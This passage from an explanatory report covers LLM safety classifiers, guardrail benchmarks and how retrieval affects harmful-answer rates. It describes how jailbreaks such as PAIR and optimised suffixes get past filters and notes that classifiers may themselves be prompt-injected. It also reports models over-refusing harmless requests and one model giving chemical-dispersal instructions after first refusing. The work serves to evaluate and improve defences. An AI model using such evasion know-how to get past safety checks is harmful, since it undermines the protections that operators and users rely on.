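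Optimising the wording of a safety prompt doesn't guarantee an improvement. Hong and colleagues tested an algorithmically optimised safety prompt on five open models. According to their main judge, harmful answers rose from 37.9 to 41.2 percent. For 17.7 percent of the jailbreak prompts, the answer changed from safe to harmful when the safety prompt was added. A second judge found a tiny improvement that could easily be chance, and a third, which looked only for the wording of a refusal, found an improvement of 2 points. Together, these results suggest that the prompt did little good.

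### Matching a prompt's meaning to written rules

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To use embeddings as a filter, the operator writes policy rules in plain language, such as "Do not explain how to make toxic gas", and computes an embedding for each one in advance. When a prompt arrives, the software computes its embedding and compares it with every rule, usually by cosine similarity:

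sim(p, r) = (p · r) / (|p| × |r|).

Here p and r are the embeddings of the prompt and the rule. The product p · r multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |p| and |r| are the lengths of the embeddings when drawn as arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96. The filter returns the highest similarity and the rule that produced it, and the operator blocks any prompt whose highest similarity is at or above a chosen threshold.

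This method handles rephrasing better than a word list does, and a new rule takes effect as soon as somebody writes it. But similarity depends heavily on subject matter. The question "How do I avoid making toxic gas when I clean the bathroom?" is very close to the rule above, although the customer wants the opposite of what the rule forbids. The method can also miss a dangerous sentence in a long message, because one sentence may barely change the embedding of the whole.

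Akinrele and Gowda tested a related detector, a simple classifier trained on embeddings of labelled prompts, with no written rules to match. On new prompts from the same sources as its training data, it caught 71 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false alarm rate. On the test with suspicious-sounding harmless prompts, it caught only 10 percent of attacks, far fewer than the classifier that weighed words. Policy matching also relies on embeddings, so it probably has similar trouble with harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

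### How Llama Guard scores a prompt

Llama Guard is Meta's family of safety classifiers, and other developers often measure their own filters against it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made the first version by further training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label text. Its input has four parts:

- the task, which is to judge either the user's message or the model's answer
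- a numbered list of forbidden categories, with descriptions
- the conversation
- the required format of the output

It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the categories that the text breaks.

Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and answers. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. They also altered some training examples so that the model would learn to apply whichever list of categories it was given. In these examples, they removed every category that the text violated from the list and changed the label to "safe". An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the list. The household shop, for example, could add a category for advice on mixing cleaning products without retraining the model.

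To turn the label into a score, the software uses the way a language model chooses words. Before it writes anything, the model computes a raw value for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts these values into probabilities. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the score is simply

s = P(first word is "unsafe" | task, policy, conversation).

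Training leaves almost all the probability on the words "unsafe" and "safe", so the score s is approximately σ(z_unsafe − z_safe). Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the words' raw values, and σ is the same function that links rewards to preferences in RLHF. The score is 0.82 if the raw value of "unsafe" is 1.5 higher than that of "safe", and 0.18 if it is 1.5 lower.

The operator then picks a threshold t and blocks the prompt if s ≥ t. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same two steps for a later version, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that Llama Guard 4 still puts "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. An operator who takes the more likely word is using a threshold of about 0.5, perhaps without realising it.

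A score of 0.82 would mean that 82 percent of prompts with that score are harmful only if the classifier were calibrated, meaning that its scores matched observed frequencies. But Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work showing that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

### How well the classifier transfers

Inan and colleagues compared the first Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. They gave each filter a single score that combines the share of harmful prompts it catches and the share of its flags that are correct, across all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1.

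| Test prompts | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own test set | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, from real conversations | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Much of Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's own test set comes from the labels, which follow the policy that Llama Guard, unlike the other two services, was trained on. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard came second. Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised its score only from 0.837 to 0.847, but adding two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, above the score of OpenAI's own service. Editing the policy text therefore helps, though examples seem to help more than category names.

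A classifier also tends to miss harms outside its categories. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 8, 26 and 6 percent of the attacks in three collections of prompt injections, while an earlier version of Semalith, a much smaller classifier, caught more than 90 percent in each. Semalith's developers ran this test and chose a task that suits it. Llama Guard 3's categories cover harmful content such as violent crime and defamation, but not instructions to ignore the system prompt.

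Meta offers a separate small classifier for attacks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. *Prompt Guard* gives example scores of 1.000 for a message of this kind and 0.001 for "Hello, world!" The classifier can process only 512 tokens at once, a few hundred words, so an operator has to split longer prompts and check each piece.

Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard is itself a language model, so prompt injection might change its classifications. They also note that they fine-tuned it only on English text.

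### Choosing a threshold

The table gives invented scores for eight messages to the household shop and shows what happens at three thresholds.

| Message | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | No | 0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| How do I kill the smell in my washing machine? | No | 0.08 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Which of your cleaners must I never mix? | No | 0.41 | Block | Pass | Pass |
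| What is the strongest rat poison you sell? | No | 0.63 | Block | Block | Pass |
| How can I shut my neighbour's dog up for good? | Yes | 0.36 | Block | Pass | Pass |
| What can I put in my flatmate's tea to make him ill? | Yes | 0.71 | Block | Block | Pass |
| Write a message that will terrify my ex-wife. | Yes | 0.88 | Block | Block | Pass |
| Which cleaners make a gas I can use on my neighbour? | Yes | 0.94 | Block | Block | Block |
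| **Miss rate** | | | **0%** | **25%** | **75%** |
| **False alarm rate** | | | **50%** | **25%** | **0%** |

Raising the threshold lets more harmful messages through and blocks fewer harmless ones. No threshold avoids both errors, because the harmless question about rat poison scores higher than the harmful one about the dog. Any threshold low enough to block the question about the dog also blocks two innocent customers.

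Llama Guard 4 shows a similar trade-off between languages. Meta's in-house results, which NVIDIA reproduces, cover answers rather than prompts. In English, the classifier missed 31 percent of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 11 percent of harmless ones. In other languages, it missed 57 percent but raised false alarms on only 3 percent. A lower threshold for those languages would catch more harmful answers but also raise more false alarms.

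The trade-off between the two error rates depends on the classifier and the mix of prompts, and a better classifier can improve one rate without worsening the other. *Exstill* (2026) compares a new filter with the strongest of four public ones and finds them within one F1 point (on a scale of 100) at detecting harm. On PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the new filter blocked 9.8 percent, while three of the public filters blocked between 17.8 and 29.2 percent. The developers were testing their own product, but the result still shows that F1 scores can obscure large differences in how often filters block harmless prompts.

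*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 safety classifiers and finds that only a few keep both false positive and false negative rates reasonably low. *Semalith v1.4* criticises IBM's Granite Guardian for flagging 54.9 percent of 532 harmless items, which is very poor, but Semalith flagged 47.4 percent of the same items.

### Safety, usefulness and speed

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* makes the widest comparison here of commercial and open filters. Kumar and colleagues tested ten dedicated filters, including Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. They also used four general-purpose language models as filters, each with three sets of instructions: a short list of forbidden categories, a detailed list with definitions, and a detailed list with an instruction to reason step by step. The paper's formulas place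 the filter after the model, but the instructions ask these four models to judge the user's query, so their results concern input filtering.

Of the five test sets of harmless prompts, three held everyday requests and two, including PHTest, held prompts that sound dangerous. Another five sets contained attacks, such as direct harmful requests, prompt injections, very long jailbreaks and "advanced" jailbreaks that had already worked on leading models. For each combination, Kumar and colleagues measured the added delay and an F1 score weighted by the number of harmful and harmless items.

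F1 is an awkward measure for a set in which every prompt is harmless. In that case it equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of prompts that the filter passes, so an F1 of 0.857 looks high but means that the filter blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts. The table converts the PHTest scores in this way and leaves the attack scores as F1.

| Filter | PHTest prompts blocked | WildJailbreak (F1) | Long jailbreaks (F1) | Advanced jailbreaks (F1) | Delay on attacks |
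|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.07 s |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.96 s |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.20 s |
| NeMo Guardrails | 13% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.69 s |
| Enkrypt AI Guardrails | 15% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 7% | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.86 s |
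| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short instructions | 23% | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 2.20 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 8.59 s |

Filters that caught more attacks generally blocked more harmless prompts. Azure blocked none of the harmless PHTest prompts but stopped very few advanced jailbreaks. Some filters also had unexpected weaknesses. For example, Bedrock did well on advanced jailbreaks but blocked about 94 percent of the prompts in a popular harmless collection (calculated from its F1 of 0.112). Many of those prompts tell the model to act as someone else, which may have looked like a jailbreak.

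Products differ in design, policy and threshold, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these. The clearest evidence for a trade-off comes from changing the instructions to a single model. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to reason step by step, it caught more attacks, but it also blocked about four times as many PHTest prompts and took over four times as long.

Mistral Large, however, did worse in all three respects with step-by-step reasoning than with detailed instructions. It blocked 30 percent of PHTest prompts instead of 21 percent, its F1 score on advanced jailbreaks fell from 0.96 to 0.79, and the delay rose from 1.6 to 8.7 seconds. The companies have since replaced all four general-purpose models, so the delays in particular may be out of date.

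Kumar and colleagues also define a loss of usefulness as the average drop in answer quality after filtering, but their results tables contain only F1 scores and delays. The study therefore shows how often harmless prompts get through, but not whether filtering makes the answers worse.

The filter with the smallest trade-offs in the table is from Enkrypt AI, where the researchers work. It was the fastest and did very well on jailbreaks, though it still blocked about 15 percent of PHTest prompts. The researchers compiled the long and advanced jailbreak sets, and members of the same group had created another of the five attack sets. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an operator choosing between products should want an independent test.

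### Filters against repeated attempts

Yeo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with each of two classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3. The moderation service checked both the prompt and the answer, and Llama Guard 3 judged the prompt and answer together, so an input filter alone would probably have done less well. Both classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, but the PAIR jailbreak still succeeded on more than half of the harmful instructions with either classifier, compared with 88 percent without one. OpenAI's service also led to many more refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest.

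The counting rule partly explains this high figure, as it did for GPT-2's toxic continuations. PAIR had up to 45 attempts at each instruction and needed only one success. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 45 attempts would produce at least one success about 60 percent of the time. A filter can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still fail against a persistent attacker. An operator can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after repeated blocks, which the experiment did not include.

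Training the same model to work out a user's intent before answering did better, cutting PAIR's success rate to 19 percent without any classifier. Yeo and colleagues had set out to promote this method. Llama also needlessly refused fewer requests with this training than without it.

### Good rankings, poor filters

Benchmarks often measure how well a detector ranks prompts. One common figure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. But an operator needs to know what share of attacks a filter catches when it blocks very few harmless prompts.

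Akinrele and Gowda tested an embedding-based detector on a large prompt injection benchmark. Given one attack and one harmless prompt, the detector ranked the pair correctly 80 percent of the time. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, however, it caught only 6 percent of the attacks, because too many harmless prompts scored as high as the attacks.

The researchers trained their own detectors on 694 prompts, repeated the training with three different samples, and tested the results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They also tested LLM Guard, an open-source filter, without retraining it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models that developers commonly adapt to classify text. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

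| Detector | Same sources as training | HarmBench and ordinary instructions | Injections and suspicious-sounding harmless prompts | Large injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted words | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Embeddings | 71% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa have nearly perfect results in the first column, but both miss about 70 percent of the attacks in the last. LLM Guard has the best result on the large injection benchmark but catches almost no attacks when harmless prompts contain suspicious words. DeBERTa's 60 percent is uncertain because the results of its three training runs had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

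A training set of 694 prompts is very small, and a commercial developer with far more data might do much better. But the test was easier than real use in one way, because Akinrele and Gowda measured the catch rates at the threshold that gave exactly 5 percent false alarms on the test data itself. An operator has to choose a threshold before the real messages arrive, and the false alarm rate may be quite different.

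Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy service. At a 1 percent rate, DeBERTa caught about 10 percent of the attacks in the large injection benchmark. Applied to the shop's 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, it would stop about 10 attacks and block 99 harmless messages.

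## How retrieval is meant to make answers safer

A detector that misses new kinds of attack or a model that gives outdated advice usually needs new training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a quicker fix because an operator can change a document without retraining anything. Operators can use RAG to make answers safer by basing them on reliable documents, applying current rules and past decisions, or giving the model harmless text to imitate.

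### From documents to a prompt

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software splits the documents into overlapping passages, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage may appear whole in the next. It indexes the passages by their embeddings and, when a query arrives, adds the k most similar passages to the prompt.

Suppose a customer asks the household shop's chatbot how to get rid of the smell in a washing machine. The shop's files contain three passages, and the question's embedding, invented for this example, is (0.6, 0.8). All the embeddings have a length of 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching components.

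| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Care guide: "Run an empty hot wash once a month." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.94 |
| Product page: "Our acidic descaler also removes odours." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80 |
| Safety sheet: "Never mix bleach with an acidic cleaner." | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 |

If k is 2, the model receives the care guide and the product page. The warning ranks last, so it is left out of the prompt, even though a customer who buys the descaler might well add bleach. The retriever ranks passages by similarity to the question, which is a poor measure of how much a warning matters.

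The prompt also includes instructions for using the passages. One template in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instructs the model to use only the retrieved text and to reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. A looser template simply instructs it to answer using the text. Like a safety instruction in the system prompt, the strict wording makes the desired behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

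### Grounding answers in documents

Grounding means basing an answer on supplied documents so that the model invents less. It can improve accuracy a lot. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-style models to answer factual questions. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt raised the share of questions on which their best model matched the reference answer from 36.1 to 50.9 percent in one collection and from 45.1 to 60.9 percent in another.

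The model had learned during fine-tuning to use such passages. When the researchers tested a model without this training on general language tests with retrieved text put in front, its accuracy was only about 24.5 percent. They suspected that it paid too much attention to irrelevant passages.

They also studied RETRO, a 2021 design that builds retrieval into the model from the start of training. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, looks up passages similar to the chunk it has just processed, and uses them to generate the next one. The researchers trained RETRO and an ordinary GPT model on the same text for the same number of steps, then compared the toxicity of versions with about 1.5 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts.

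| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval from the training text | Retrieval from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in names, places and similar details | 39.9% | 37.4% | Not reported |
| Trick questions with a true answer ranked first | 23.4% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Probability of toxic output | 37% | 40% | 35% |

Retrieval from the training text made the model slightly more accurate and slightly more toxic. The gain in accuracy depended on how the model chose its next token. In the first row, it always chose the most probable one. When it chose with some randomness, as most chatbots do, the error rate hardly changed, at 52.4 percent without retrieval and 52.1 percent with it.

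The output was more toxic when the retrieved passages were more toxic. Passages from the training text had an average toxicity score of 0.177, compared with 0.132 for those from Wikipedia. With the training text, choosing the two least toxic of the ten nearest passages lowered the probability of toxic output only from 40 to 39 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chosen passages were less similar to the prompt and so had less influence on the model. In their conclusion, they list lower toxicity among the consistent benefits of retrieval, but their results show it only for Wikipedia.

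Fewer factual errors are weak evidence of fewer harmful answers. Grounding prevents harm caused by the error itself, such as a false claim that a cleaner is safe to drink, but it doesn't prevent harm from giving accurate instructions to a customer who wants to gas a neighbour.

### Retrieving current rules

Retrieval can also supply the rules for judging an answer. Suleymanov and colleagues retrieve the policy passages most similar to a model's answer. One agent, a language model with a set role, then argues that the answer is unsafe, and another defends it. After two rounds of debate, a third agent scores the answer on policy violation and practical danger, each from 1 to 3. An answer with a total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe.

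To see whether the system could apply new rules without training, the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. The system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the underlying model alone. The four-edit difference could easily be chance, but the result shows that the system works on a task far from its original one.

The choice of documents had a clearer effect. On 300 test conversations, the system's accuracy rose from 84.0 percent with one industry safety standard to 88.7 percent when the researchers added OpenAI's usage policies. With a different underlying model, accuracy was 82.3 percent with the industry standard alone and 83.3 percent without retrieval, so retrieving from an incomplete set of rules may not improve accuracy.

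A long policy is also harder to search, because a filter that reads its policy at run time has to work out which clauses apply (*LPG*, 2026). *RePolicy* (2026) trains a filter to choose the right policy from a set that includes unrelated ones and decoys, and only then gives it the full text. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree and works down to the relevant one. On 7,033 test cases, it found the right policy 93.1 percent of the time and judged safety correctly 93.7 percent of the time. The two steps together took 240 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a live chatbot.

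While these experiments measure judgements about text, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a model's answers in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. They wrote 107 safety rules and gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, a tool for looking them up when a request seemed risky. The table shows averages over five collections of harmful or risky prompts and five of harmless ones.

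| Setup | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Rule lookup | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Rule lookup after further training | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Rule lookup made the answers much safer, but a one-sentence reminder produced more than half of the gain. Lookup also caused many more refusals. The model refused 72 percent of the hardest set of harmless prompts, up from 15 percent with no safety instruction. When the software always inserted rules, the models tended to match harmless requests to prohibitions that didn't apply.

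Further training appears to remove this drawback, but the last row of the table deserves some caution. The same safety classifier provided the reward during training and scored the model afterwards, so the model may have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular. The harmless training prompts also came from the same family as those in the hardest test. Neither problem affects the first three rows, which involved no extra training.

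### Retrieving past decisions

Written rules are often vague about borderline cases, and examples can show how to classify them. In *Class-RAG* (2024), Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta built a classifier for prompts to image generators. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, with short explanations. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters then estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

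Class-RAG and a similar classifier without retrieval both scored a perfect 1.0 on prompts from the same source as their training data. The score is the combined measure that Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard. Retrieval helped on an unfamiliar collection of prompts, where the classifier without it scored 0.165. Class-RAG scored 0.229 there with its original 7,050 examples, and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 new ones without retraining the model. They estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

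Even a small addition helped. Averaged over plain prompts and versions with typing errors, odd spacing and similar disguises, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 new examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691. (The paper's table prints 0.912 for the last figure, but its rows average about 0.68.)

The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so the result shows how well the system handles a problem that someone has already found. The main test may also have been too easy, because all its safe prompts were photo captions, while the unsafe ones came from a separate set of prompts for image generators. The retrieved examples could have helped the classifier recognise the style of a caption. Chen and colleagues measured only how well the system labelled prompts, not how many harmful images it would prevent.

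In another experiment, the researchers reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier then switched to "unsafe" for more than 99 percent of the safe prompts it had previously labelled correctly, but switched to "safe" for only 12 percent of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training. An operator could therefore use new examples to forbid something, but would have much more trouble using them to permit it.

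*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by basing each decision on past cases. Its system, CaseLaw, turns a social media post into a structured summary with key quotations and retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post reaches that threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a person if no case qualifies.

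The researchers work for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote. They tested how well CaseLaw classified hostility between men and women, using 50,000 posts that expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, partly through new exemptions. CaseLaw's average recall, the share of posts at each level that it identified correctly, fell from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. Class-RAG's fell from 78.6 to 66.1 percent, which fits its earlier difficulty with examples of permitted content.

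The system needs no retraining after a policy change, but someone still has to relabel the affected cases. Lu and colleagues also warn that accuracy depends on how complete, balanced and current the library is. They tested the system on posts written by people rather than a language model, so the results show that precedents can keep a filter up to date but don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers.

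### Retrieving harmless examples

A system can rewrite a toxic text instead of blocking it. *RAG Meets Detox* (Řehulka and Šuppa, 2024) describes an entry in a competition to remove toxicity from sentences in nine languages while keeping their meaning. For each toxic sentence, the software found the ten most similar sentences in a database of toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites, then gave those pairs to Llama 3 as examples.

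The competition multiplied scores for non-toxicity, preserved meaning and grammatical quality, so a non-toxic rewrite that lost the meaning scored very low. Retrieval raised the average score from 0.380 to 0.403. The score rose from 0.530 to 0.576 in German, but only from 0.525 to 0.527 in English. Later changes to the prompt and the retriever raised the average to 0.424.

The final system came fifth when people judged the rewrites. In German it scored 0.85, above the 0.71 for human-written versions, but in Hindi it scored 0.52 against their 0.97. For Amharic, the researchers stopped using the model and instead deleted words on a toxic list. The scores combine three qualities, so they do not show how much retrieval reduced toxicity.

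Harmless examples can also guide a chatbot's first reply. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023), Meade, Gella and colleagues retrieved conversations in which someone had responded well to an offensive remark like the one the chatbot had to answer. They put ten of these in the prompt of OPT-30B, a model without feedback training. Human raters found the resulting replies more prosocial than those of the same model without examples in 71 percent of comparisons and less prosocial in 9 percent, with the rest tied.

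On a second dataset that was less like the retrieved examples, the figures were 57 and 14 percent. Randomly chosen examples also made replies safer. Similar examples worked better on the first dataset, but their advantage was less consistent on the second. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model good behaviour of any kind, which does not require a retriever.

Meade and colleagues' results on engagingness are mixed, although they report no loss. On the first dataset, raters found replies without examples more engaging in 46 percent of comparisons and replies with examples more engaging in 35 percent. On the second, the examples made the replies more engaging.

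A newer system retrieves arguments against hate speech. *Adversarial Generation of Multi-Turn Debates for Hate Speech Mitigation* (Bayat, Gensale and Cagliero, 2026) reports toxicity of 12.8 percent for the system's replies, compared with 18.8 percent for an earlier method. Both methods use retrieval, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of retrieval itself. Human raters found the system's replies more persuasive and relevant than those of models without retrieval, but that comparison included no toxicity figures.

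### The case for a clean collection

These uses encourage the hypothesis that if a model is safe and every document in the collection is harmless, the answers will be safe too. This is plausible because a grounded model should take its content from the documents, and RETRO's output became less toxic when it retrieved from Wikipedia instead of its training text. An operator can also review a few hundred documents, but not all the text used to train a large model. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced RETRO, adds that updating a collection costs orders of magnitude less than retraining, but warns that the selection of documents can introduce bias.

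But for the hypothesis to hold, the documents must be clean, the model must not add dangerous knowledge of its own, and a harmless passage must stay harmless whatever the user asks. The shop's safety sheets fail this last condition because they name the dangerous mixtures. The extra text also must not make the model less likely to refuse, which researchers have since tested directly.

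## Why retrieval can raise the rate of harmful answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether a safe model and a clean document collection together give safe answers. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave harmful answers markedly more often with the passages. The rate for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.3 percent without the passages to 9.2 percent with them.

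### Harmful answers from safe passages

The questions came from nine public collections, including AdvBench and part of HarmBench, and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. For each question, a keyword retriever picked five passages from more than 20 million. The prompt told the models to use only those passages or, in the test without retrieval, only their own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The results were nearly the same when the models could use both the passages and their own knowledge.

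An and colleagues then checked whether the passages themselves contained harmful answers. They used two language models to flag such passages and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe if even one was unsafe, and 94.7 percent of the sets were safe.

The table shows the share of harmful answers. The last column is calculated from the two before it, weighted by how many sets were safe and unsafe.

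| Model | No passages | Safe set | Unsafe set | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
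| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

For Llama 3 8B, the calculation is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%.

Unsafe sets of passages were much more likely to lead to harmful answers than safe sets, but they were rare. About 82 percent of Llama 3 8B's harmful answers came from safe sets, so removing every unsafe passage would have prevented fewer than a fifth of them. Adding passages also increased the number of risk categories in which the model gave harmful answers from 7 to all 16.

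Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust model. Its rate of harmful answers roughly tripled, but the increase was only about 70 per 10,000 harmful questions, compared with about 890 for Llama 3 8B. Zephyr, an open model without safety alignment, was already so unsafe that the passages made almost no difference.

Google's Gemma 7B looks slightly safer with retrieval, mainly because it was bad at using the passages it was given. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered 42.5 percent correctly and refused 22.2 percent. The other ten models answered at least 63 percent correctly and refused fewer than 5 percent. A model that often misses harmless answers in the passages will often miss harmful ones too.

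All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Some of the risk categories are also debatable for a system that retrieves documents. For example, An and colleagues point out that answering legal questions may be acceptable if the documents are statutes.

Retrieval did make one kind of attack harder. The researchers used an algorithm to find text that would jailbreak Llama 3 8B when added to a question without retrieved passages. Most of these additions stopped working once the prompt included passages. Additions optimised with the passages in place worked better, but they were less reliable because they also changed which passages the retriever found.

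### When the documents contain the answer

An and colleagues had to take whatever passages the retriever found. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, then put 346 of these to five open models, most of them newer than the models in the earlier study. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

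- with no documents
- with one article that contained all or part of the answer
- with two or three articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer
- with random articles on harmless subjects such as birds, usually three

The researchers measured accuracy and harm separately. An answer counted as accurate if it gave the specific information in a reference answer, such as a named method. It counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers labelled it unsafe. The percentages in the table are accuracy on harmful questions. The paper shows judged harm only in a chart, so the last column gives only the direction of change.

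| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random | Judged harm with same-topic articles, compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | About the same or lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | About the same or lower |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | About the same or lower |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | Slightly higher, but very low |
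| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | Higher |

All five models were far more likely to give the forbidden information when an article contained it, and their answers were also judged most harmful in this condition. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 still withheld the information more than half the time. Unlike Gemma 7B, they didn't seem safe just because they failed to find the information, since all five models used the documents to answer at least 82 percent of harmless questions correctly.

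The results for same-topic articles only partly support An and colleagues. Qwen became clearly more harmful, but three of the other models did not. In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent without documents. Given same-topic articles, it responded that they didn't contain the answer, then gave instructions anyway.

With these articles, Qwen gave more answers that were judged harmful, but its accuracy hardly rose, so many of the extra harmful answers probably lacked the specific information in the reference answer. The classifiers also did not flag every accurate answer as harmful. They missed some that they probably should have flagged, often about historical events or non-violent crimes, and did not flag others that came with a disclaimer about educational use.

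The choice of questions may explain part of the difference between the studies. Many questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* ask for a particular fact that a model may not know, such as a method described in an extremist book. An and colleagues also included requests for guides and speeches, which a model can write from general knowledge once it stops refusing. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests to write harmful content and requests for specialised legal and medical advice.

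Random articles gave the safest behaviour in every model, partly because the models refused for lack of information. When Phi-4 was asked about causing fatal car accidents without any documents, it called the request inappropriate. With random articles, it replied that the articles were about gardening and did not mention the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that this kind of refusal should not count as true safety, because the model has not shown that it is unwilling to help. It might answer once the retriever finds an article with the relevant information.

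### How far the judges agree

The three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

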